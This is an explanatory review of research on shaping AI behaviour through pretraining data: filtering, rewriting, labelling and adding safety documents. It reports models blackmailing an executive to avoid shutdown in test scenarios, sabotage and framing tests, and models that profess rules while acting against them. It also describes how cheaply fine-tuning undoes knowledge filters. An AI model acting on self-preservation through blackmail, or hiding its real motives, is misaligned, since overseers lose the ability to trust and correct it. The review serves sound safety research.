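An assistant that insults people against its developers' wishes is misaligned in a mild sense. The misconduct that worries safety researchers most is harder to recognise. A classifier can usually detect abuse from the words alone, but whether a sentence is a lie depends on whether the model represents it as false. Finding a single direction for toxicity is therefore weak evidence that a model also has a single direction for deception or power-seeking. Li and colleagues leave other kinds of misconduct to future work. Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal with documents about misaligned AIs, but only when those documents were present throughout training.

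Filtering may work differently on harmful knowledge than on toxicity. EleutherAI notes that filtering has given lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. In Li and colleagues' test, strong steering cut the success rate of attacks to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 4chan. With only 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

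EleutherAI suggests that a model may need to understand harm to avoid a general tendency such as abusiveness, but not to remain ignorant of specific facts. Any fluent model has the words for an insult, so deleting insults from its training data can't remove its ability to produce one. A laboratory procedure, however, contains specific facts that a model can't easily reconstruct from everyday language.

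## Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering out dangerous knowledge differs from the other cases because developers want the model to lose an ability. Accurate text about pathogens clearly makes a model better at biology. The important question is how far the loss spreads, for instance whether a model that has read little about dangerous pathogens also becomes worse at ordinary biology, or at code.

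Developers accept some loss of capability from filtering because knowledge is hard to remove after training. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still contains the answers, and people can often extract them with a clever prompt or a little further training. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited pretraining filters to justify releasing a model's weights.

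### Removing whole documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents. They tested the models on WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to such weapons.

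Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 points. The models did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy. A stricter filter mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Choosing the filter was difficult. In tests on synthetic documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. Running it on the whole dataset was too expensive, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller classifier, and in one version used Sonnet to check what the smaller one flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents used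 to choose the classifier.

EleutherAI used a cruder filter and got a larger effect. Its researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. On a labelled sample, the list caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In a less strict version, the researchers kept flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless.

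They also had to repair the benchmark, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions. The table shows the results for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

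| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Word list throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Word list, with classifier review in midtraining | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

When the model couldn't compare the answers, filtering lowered its score to the level of guessing. Filtering with the word list alone barely changed general ability, while adding the classifier raised it. Nearly all of that rise came from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model in general. The gentler filter also replaced the deleted documents with approved science documents, which may have protected ordinary scientific knowledge.

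Anthropic has nevertheless decided against relying on filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons, according to an employee who works on safeguards. The employee said that removing only closely related text had a small effect, and that a filter broad enough to work would probably have removed much of the biology and chemistry that scientists need. The employee gave no figures, so this account is hard to compare with the published experiments. The two sets of results may be compatible, because EleutherAI tested factual recall in a small model, while Anthropic needed to make much more capable models unhelpful for weapons development even when they can search for information.

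### Removing passages

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes only the relevant words. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead while preserving biology, the most closely related field. For example, an article about water-saving farms might mention in passing that sterile growing conditions reduce the risk of food poisoning. A token-level filter could remove that mention and keep the rest of the article.

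To label the words, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to medical text, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute. They treated the flagged words in two ways. In the first, the model could still read the words but was not trained to predict them. The second also replaced the words with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

With models of 521 million parameters, they varied how much text each filter removed. For the same loss of medical skill, removing words did less damage to biology than removing documents. For the largest models, they expressed the loss as a slowdown in computing:

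slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing words with markers gave one of more than 7,000. The second figure is probably rough. The largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the main series.

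Other tests support the general result. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two medical exams. Removing words slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Their answers to common health questions were often irrelevant or false, while those to ordinary requests were about as good as before.

The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

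### Protein models

Some biological models learn from proteins much as language models learn from text. Researchers hide some of the amino acids in a sequence and train the model to fill them in. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and some leave viral data out of the training set to reduce the risk of misuse. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, and outside researchers tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026).

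The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data.

Removing all proteins labelled as viral from the training data harmed performance almost entirely on viral proteins, and the harm grew with model size. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The harm grew because larger unfiltered models kept learning about viruses, while the filtered ones had little viral data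 to learn from. On a test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 on others.

The loss was also selective among viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, its performance on the others hardly changed. This is useful for a developer who wants to protect related research, but a narrow filter can't be expected to suppress knowledge of viruses in general. The loss also varied widely between families. A single family accounted for most of the average loss, and for some others the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one.

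### Why the protein filter was cheap to undo

Training on the removed families restored the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, restoring the largest model's ability to fill in viral sequences, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

This can be reconciled with EleutherAI's report that its filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. EleutherAI was comparing filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ten thousand steps is far more than that, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost only about 50 dollars.

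The amounts of computing are similar too. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

operations for the attack on EleutherAI's model. The largest protein model needed between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹. By this measure, the protein filter was no easier to undo than the language-model filter. The earlier result looked more durable mainly because EleutherAI measured durability in steps and tokens.

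The availability of data may be a more important difference. The removed protein sequences are mostly public and already organised, and the cost estimate doesn't include the work of finding them. EleutherAI argues that someone attacking a language model would struggle to collect good training text, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But its researchers used a ready-made collection of papers, so their experiment doesn't show how much a shortage of data would protect a model.

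Some of the lost ability came back without any of the removed data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but it still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

Filtering also does not stop a language model from using information in its prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on such topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage with the answer.

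It isn't clear how durable filtering will be in much larger models. The share of the original training needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models, but Rathi and Radford found it shrank in their language models. One relevant difference is that the protein models all had the same amount of training data, while the larger language models had more. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

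### Image generators

*No Safe Dose* gives the clearest support for removing harmful content. It trained the same image generator several times on about 8 million images, changing only the share that a classifier had marked as unsafe, such as images of violence or nudity. Each model received 9,000 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 ordinary ones. The last column of the table measures how much the generated images differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

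| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output, risky prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Difference from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 |

Removing unsafe images from the training data reduced the rate of unsafe output across all prompts from 26.4% to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of quality. A second training run reproduced the main results to within 0.4 points, which makes them more reliable than most pretraining results for language models. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 8 million, but 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million.

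The researchers tried to get the rate below 16.6% by keeping only images that four classifiers all rated safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Most of the original training images had come from other image generators, and switching to filtered real photographs raised the rate to 23.1%. Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content but made little difference to hateful scenes or self-harm, perhaps because these depend more on how ordinary elements combine.

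Fine-tuning on attractive images, all rated safe by the four classifiers, then undid much of the benefit. The fully filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, close to the initial rate of the model with the most unsafe training data. That model's rate rose too, so the filtered model kept an advantage of 6.9 points, down from 9.8. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the generator better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

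### Ability and inclination

None of these studies measured whether filtering changes a model's inclination to misbehave. The Anthropic and EleutherAI experiments tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and EleutherAI's models had not been trained to act as assistants. The idea of misbehavior doesn't apply to a protein model. If an image generator hasn't been trained to refuse, its response to a risky prompt mostly reflects what it is able to draw. Unsafe images in response to ordinary prompts might suggest something like an inclination, but their rate was about 1% regardless of the training data.

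Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could still learn to refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen the medical words refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

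This differs from the results on toxic text, where exposure seemed to help later training. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse a removed subject just by noticing unfamiliar words, whereas abuse consists largely of familiar ones. Consistent with this, their filtered models could recognise medical text but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The test is a useful measure of how easily a developer can teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't measure whether the model would deceive anyone or seek power.

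These results therefore support filtering as a protection against misuse, but they don't show how it affects misalignment, because a model could do poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge and still deceive its users.

Chen and colleagues propose also removing research on how AIs could deceive people or sabotage their work. They think this might make models both less able and less inclined to do these things. The experiments on weapons and medicine make the loss of ability plausible, but researchers would need to test separately whether models become less inclined, as Tice and colleagues did for writing about AI. For dangerous biology, researchers could run such a test without pretraining new models, because EleutherAI has released its filtered and unfiltered base models. They could give both the same post-training and compare how often each misbehaves.

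## Rewriting, labelling or adding text instead of deleting it

Filtering suits dangerous knowledge because the developer wants to keep it out of the model. Most other harmful text also contains something worth keeping. A web page that shows a postcard of a lynching, for example, is also a historical record, and if a developer deletes every such page, the model will be worse at answering questions about lynching. The developer could instead rewrite the page, keep it with a warning label, or leave it unchanged and add other text to teach the model better conduct.

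### From deletion to moral education

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested deletion, rewriting and several additions in turn. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers scored each web page for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.

The first model trained on everything, and the second only on pages that scored 0. For the third, a Llama model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. The page with the lynching postcard became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. For the fourth, the researchers turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.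 The fifth model also trained on articles that drew moral lessons from those dialogues.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, and afterwards nearly all harmful requests failed. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Such training contains nothing harmful but often weakens refusals. The table shows the models' scores on standard benchmarks and their attack success rates after this fine-tuning.

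| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% |
| Plus warning labels and guided decoding | about 8% | not reported | not reported |

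Filtering here left average ability almost unchanged and made the model slightly less safe, whereas people usually worry that it will make a model safer but less capable. Rewriting improved both scores. The full set of additions lowered the mathematics score by about a third, but all the models were so poor at mathematics that the drop may be due to chance.

The results of the later steps are less surprising than those of the first two, because the test measures refusal and the added dialogues consist of refusals. They show that a model retains refusal behaviour better if its training data included refusals throughout pretraining, but not that it has become more honest or less inclined to seek power. The new models may also have partly copied the style of the safety-trained Llama model that wrote the added text.

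The full method also reduced harmful completions before any post-training. When the researchers gave base models the beginning of a harmful text to complete, the attack success rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the one trained with all the additions. On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the safer model was at least as helpful as the standard one, although Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

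Rewriting takes a good deal of computing. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so producing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about

2 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10²¹

operations. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹, so the rewriting added around a quarter to the cost. For a much larger model trained on the same text, the extra share would be far smaller.

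### Why the safest data did worse

Maini and colleagues think the safe-only model did worse because it was trained on almost no harmful text, so it never learned how to respond to it. This agrees with the experiments on 4chan posts, where training a model on some abusive text made it easier to make the model less abusive afterwards.

But the filter may also have made the training data less varied. The researchers set their classifiers to catch as much harmful text as possible, and the classifiers also flagged some harmless pages. A model trained on less varied text might retain its later training less well, whatever the removed pages were about.

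The benchmark scores count against this second explanation, since a model trained on less varied text would probably have done worse on general knowledge. The results from the rewritten pages are consistent with both explanations, because those pages restored the missing subjects but also added a dozen new formats and explicit statements of what was wrong. To separate the explanations, researchers could delete the same number of harmless pages at random, or add harmless pages rewritten in the same dozen formats. Maini and colleagues report neither comparison. The loss of topics seems the more likely cause, but nobody has tested it.

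The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% might also be chance, though a follow-up by several of the same researchers gives some support for a real effect. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained one model only on safe text and three others that also received rewritten pages and refusals. The safe-only model was the least safe of the four base models. However, none of the four was trained on unaltered data, so the result doesn't show that deletion is worse than doing nothing. Readers of *Synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero*, an online post about a different method, noticed that filtering did worse than the baseline there too, and one asked whether that was noise.

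These results don't apply to every kind of filtering. Removing writing about AI lowered misalignment in Tice and colleagues' models, and removing toxic pages reliably makes a base model less toxic. In Maini's test, a model has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it, which is the sort of task where ignorance of harm would hurt performance most.

### Labelling bad text

The idea of keeping bad text and labelling it goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every sentence in the training data automatically and put a marker in front of it, one marker for good sentences and another for bad ones. Ordinary training raises log p(x), the log-probability of a document x. Training with labels instead raises

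log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its label. The model therefore learns what both kinds of sentence look like and which label goes with which. When someone uses the model, the developer supplies the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows it. Inoculation prompting uses much the same trick in fine-tuning, since there too the context accounts for the bad behaviour and its absence later leaves the behaviour out.

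The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. The researchers tried to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code. Labels lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output by more than 90%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models also predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than models trained in the ordinary way.

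Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, dropping the worst documents and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering was competitive with labels, and beat them on code formatting. But for personal information and code, it moved the models' output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. GPT-3, a much larger model, served as the standard of general ability. On a test of whether Python code worked, filtering matched ordinary training on one measure, and labels did worse than both.

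Labels worked best when they were present from the start. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels from the halfway point and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Even a tenth is a much larger share of training than post-training usually gets. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is easier to avoid teaching a model unwanted behaviour than to remove it later.

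Maini and colleagues adapted the method to a larger model. They scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages, at about 5% of the positions, and never put it in safe ones. When the model generates text, they use the marker to detect harmful continuations. At each step, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% combines the effects of the labels and this search.

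The attack success rate was about 30% when labels were added only in fine-tuning, compared with 8% when they were added early. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that labels have to come early, but the comparison seems biased towards their conclusion. The model with late labels had standard pretraining, while the one with early labels was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. A fairer comparison would measure each model against its own baseline, which was 38.8% for the standard model and 20.0% for the other. Early labels still reduce the rate more, by about 12 points rather than 9, but that difference is much smaller than the one between 30% and 8%.

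Labels have limits that deletion doesn't share. A model trained on labelled text can still write the bad text, and anyone who controls the marker can ask for it, so labels offer no protection for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights are public. Labels also seem to be better at controlling how a model writes than what it believes. When Slocum and colleagues added notices saying that a document was false, the notices did little to stop a model from believing the document's more plausible claims. And when Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that produced toxic text, the search grew more successful through all ten rounds, although the model trained with labels resisted much better than the ordinary one.

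### When safety text should arrive

Sam and colleagues used the same additions as Maini and colleagues and changed only when the additions began. All four models started from the same 600-billion-token training plan. One received the additions from the beginning. Two others trained on safe-only text first, then received the additions after 20% and 60% of training, respectively. The fourth, the safe-only model, never received them.

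The best time to start the additions depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, the base models and the finished assistants were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of training. After further training on mathematics, the models that started at 20% were safest. With the guided search, an immediate start was best in all three cases, presumably because the search relies on the model's sense of what the warning marker means, and an early start gives the model more time to learn it. A simple probe of the models' activations also separated safe from unsafe text more accurately when the training data had included the labels from the start.

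Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language, but they didn't test this. The model that started training on the added text late also trained on less of it. More added text didn't always make a model safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

Starting the additions early didn't harm ability. Average benchmark scores ranged from 37.2% for the model with additions throughout to 35.6% for the one that got them after 60% of training, and the safe-only model scored 36.1%. On school mathematics, the model with additions throughout scored 7.4% and the nearest equivalent in Maini's table scored 4.7%, which is another reason not to read much into the mathematics scores.

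Lu and colleagues studied the end of pretraining, using six copies of a small model that differed only in the last text they were trained on before post-training. They trained two copies on the same web text and the same examples of harm accompanied by criticism, but in opposite orders. Later preference training unrelated to safety weakened the models' refusals. On three sets of harmful requests, refusals fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the copy trained on the examples of harm last. They fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy trained on them first, about as much as if it had never been trained on them.

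This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' preference for a fairly early start, because their additions continued until the end once they began, so all three of those models finished pretraining on safety text. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer shouldn't stop early, whatever the best time to begin is.

The benefit in Lu's experiment shrank as the final text became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points when that text amounted to 1% of earlier training to 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.01%. The protected model also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. When a separate classifier scored the answers for harm instead of refusals, the protected model differed at most weakly from the ordinary one, so the surviving effect may have been mostly a tendency to refuse.

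### Good conduct and the reasons for it

Most of these tests concern requests that a model should refuse, but Anthropic's work on blackmail concerns something closer to misalignment, in which the model itself chooses to do wrong. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI managing a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options and says it has not seen such behaviour in real use.

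Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of scenarios nearly identical to those in their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which Claude resisted the temptation to misbehave in these scenarios. The average rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then collected new answers with an extra instruction that told Claude to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. Claude still resisted temptation in these answers, but now it usually discussed why. Training on them lowered misconduct to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

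In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself isn't tempted to misbehave. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Without the last step of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%.

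Training on examples close to the test can also hide misbehaviour that appears in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on ethical advice did better on a broad set of other alignment tests than the one trained on the scenarios.

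Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles earlier in training, by training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This experiment started from a different model and counted only blackmail, so the 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above. About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI's thoughts as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Many involved only an awkward conversation with a user, and none was about blackmail. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, and the advantage persisted after reinforcement learning.

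Including reasons may not be the only thing that made these datasets work. The answers with reasons were also better written and more careful, and they were produced with an instruction to be honest and defer to people. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

### Whether fiction was to blame

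Anthropic publicly blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by The Next Web. According to the technical post, Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

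There is some evidence for this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Misconduct also decreased during reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was probably not rewarding it. The stories about admirable AIs improved conduct without any change to the later training.

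This makes a good case that the behaviour came from pretraining, but it doesn't identify the text responsible. The model could have learned it from writing about people, since the web has many accounts of human blackmailers, and unfaithful executives with compromising emails are common in thrillers that have no AI in them. The experiment also compared a model trained on the stories with one given no extra documents, rather than with one trained on stories about a neutral subject. Above all, Anthropic didn't remove the fiction about AI, retrain the model and run the test again. Tice and colleagues came closest when they deleted writing about AI, but their model was much smaller and their filter didn't single out fiction.

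The ethical advice contained no fiction about AI and worked about as well as anything else Anthropic tried, so a developer could use it without deciding whether such fiction contributed to the problem.

### When later training disagrees

The strongest evidence against relying on added documents comes from *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, whose rules favour crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained another copy on documents about clerks who save money.

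Both copies then had general training as assistants, followed by 8,192 examples of the task. In every example, the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. In later tests where the two motives led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second saved money 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the models generalised from the examples, as supporters of the method would hope.

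The researchers then repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to show the opposite motive. The first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, while the second copy still saved money 46% of the time. Other models with 12 and 27 billion parameters were similarly easy to redirect, and more documents helped only a little.

Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. The version that followed the charter and the one that mostly ignored it knew its rules equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

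The 2% is less startling than it sounds, because the other 98% of the examples said nothing about which motive was right. Suppose that the documents leave a model favouring the charter by 9 to 1, and that each conflicting example makes the money-saving motive 2.5% more likely relative to the charter. Together, 164 examples multiply the odds by

1.025¹⁶⁴ ≈ 57

which turns 9 to 1 for the charter into about 6 to 1 against it. The model would then follow the charter about 14% of the time. The invented 2.5% fits the result by design, but it shows how little each example has to teach when nothing in the fine-tuning data pulls the other way. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the remaining answers were good ones and so counted as evidence for a good character, bad health advice needed a 25% share to have a visible effect.

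This account doesn't explain why most of the documents' effect disappeared in another version, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured saving money and the rest fitted both. The opposing examples should have cancelled out. Perhaps the conflict between them taught the models to weigh each case by its price. Price had made little difference to the first copy before it was trained on the 2% of money-saving examples, but afterwards it followed the charter less and less as the crew the charter required became more expensive.

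Baines and colleagues also found weaknesses when there were no conflicting examples. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two remaining rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% otherwise. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two rules with documents that only described the rules.

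The documents' effect also depended on the method of later training. They raised another model's rate of charter-following by 34 points when that training used supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

In most cases the researchers trained one model per condition. Assigning crews is also very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. The researchers say that AI companies probably have better methods than those the researchers could copy from public sources.

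### What could reconcile the results

Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas a small part of the fine-tuning in the shipping experiments pushed against them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A University of Oxford notice about a separate study similarly reports that training on a constitution made models less likely to blackmail, but that some of the benefits faded under pressure or when values conflicted.

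The familiarity of the values may matter too. Baines and colleagues invented their charter so that nothing in pretraining would support it. The values in Anthropic's constitution are mostly honesty, care and respect for legitimate authority, which appear in millions of other places in pretraining data. A few contrary examples might outweigh 190 million tokens about an imaginary shipping office more easily than they could outweigh most of what people have written about right and wrong. Pretraining data also contains plenty of support for saving money, which could be why the money-saving lesson survived better than the charter. An experiment with familiar values and the same 2% of conflicting examples would help to settle this.

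A lack of reasons is a less convincing explanation, because the charter documents gave reasons as well as rules. One contains a long argument that a clerk who makes informal exceptions leaves auditors unable to check whether an assignment was fair. The models could recite this material, but their choices still didn't follow it.

The amount of good fine-tuning data doesn't explain the difference either. In experiments on its *Model Spec Midtraining* method, Anthropic kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of later examples of aligned behaviour from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents reduced misconduct at every point in this range, as long as they taught the same thing as the examples. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, also found that documents improved results on most of their alignment tests and often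 added to the benefit of fine-tuning, with little effect on capability.

OpenAI's result is harder to explain, because its reasoning training didn't reward misconduct, yet the documents' effect still mostly vanished. OpenAI's later training contained no aligned examples for the documents to build on. Baines's reinforcement learning also involved no bad examples and weakened what the model had learned. Training on tasks with a measurable score may teach a model to pursue the score, and documents about character may have little influence on the model unless the score also rewards character.

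If this is right, a developer who adds documents about good conduct still has to examine the later training data. A few examples that reward the wrong motive can undo the effect of those documents when the rest are neutral, so they are a better target for deletion than most harmful pages in pretraining. They may be hard to find, because a filter for harmful text would not flag an example in which a clerk picks the cheaper crew.
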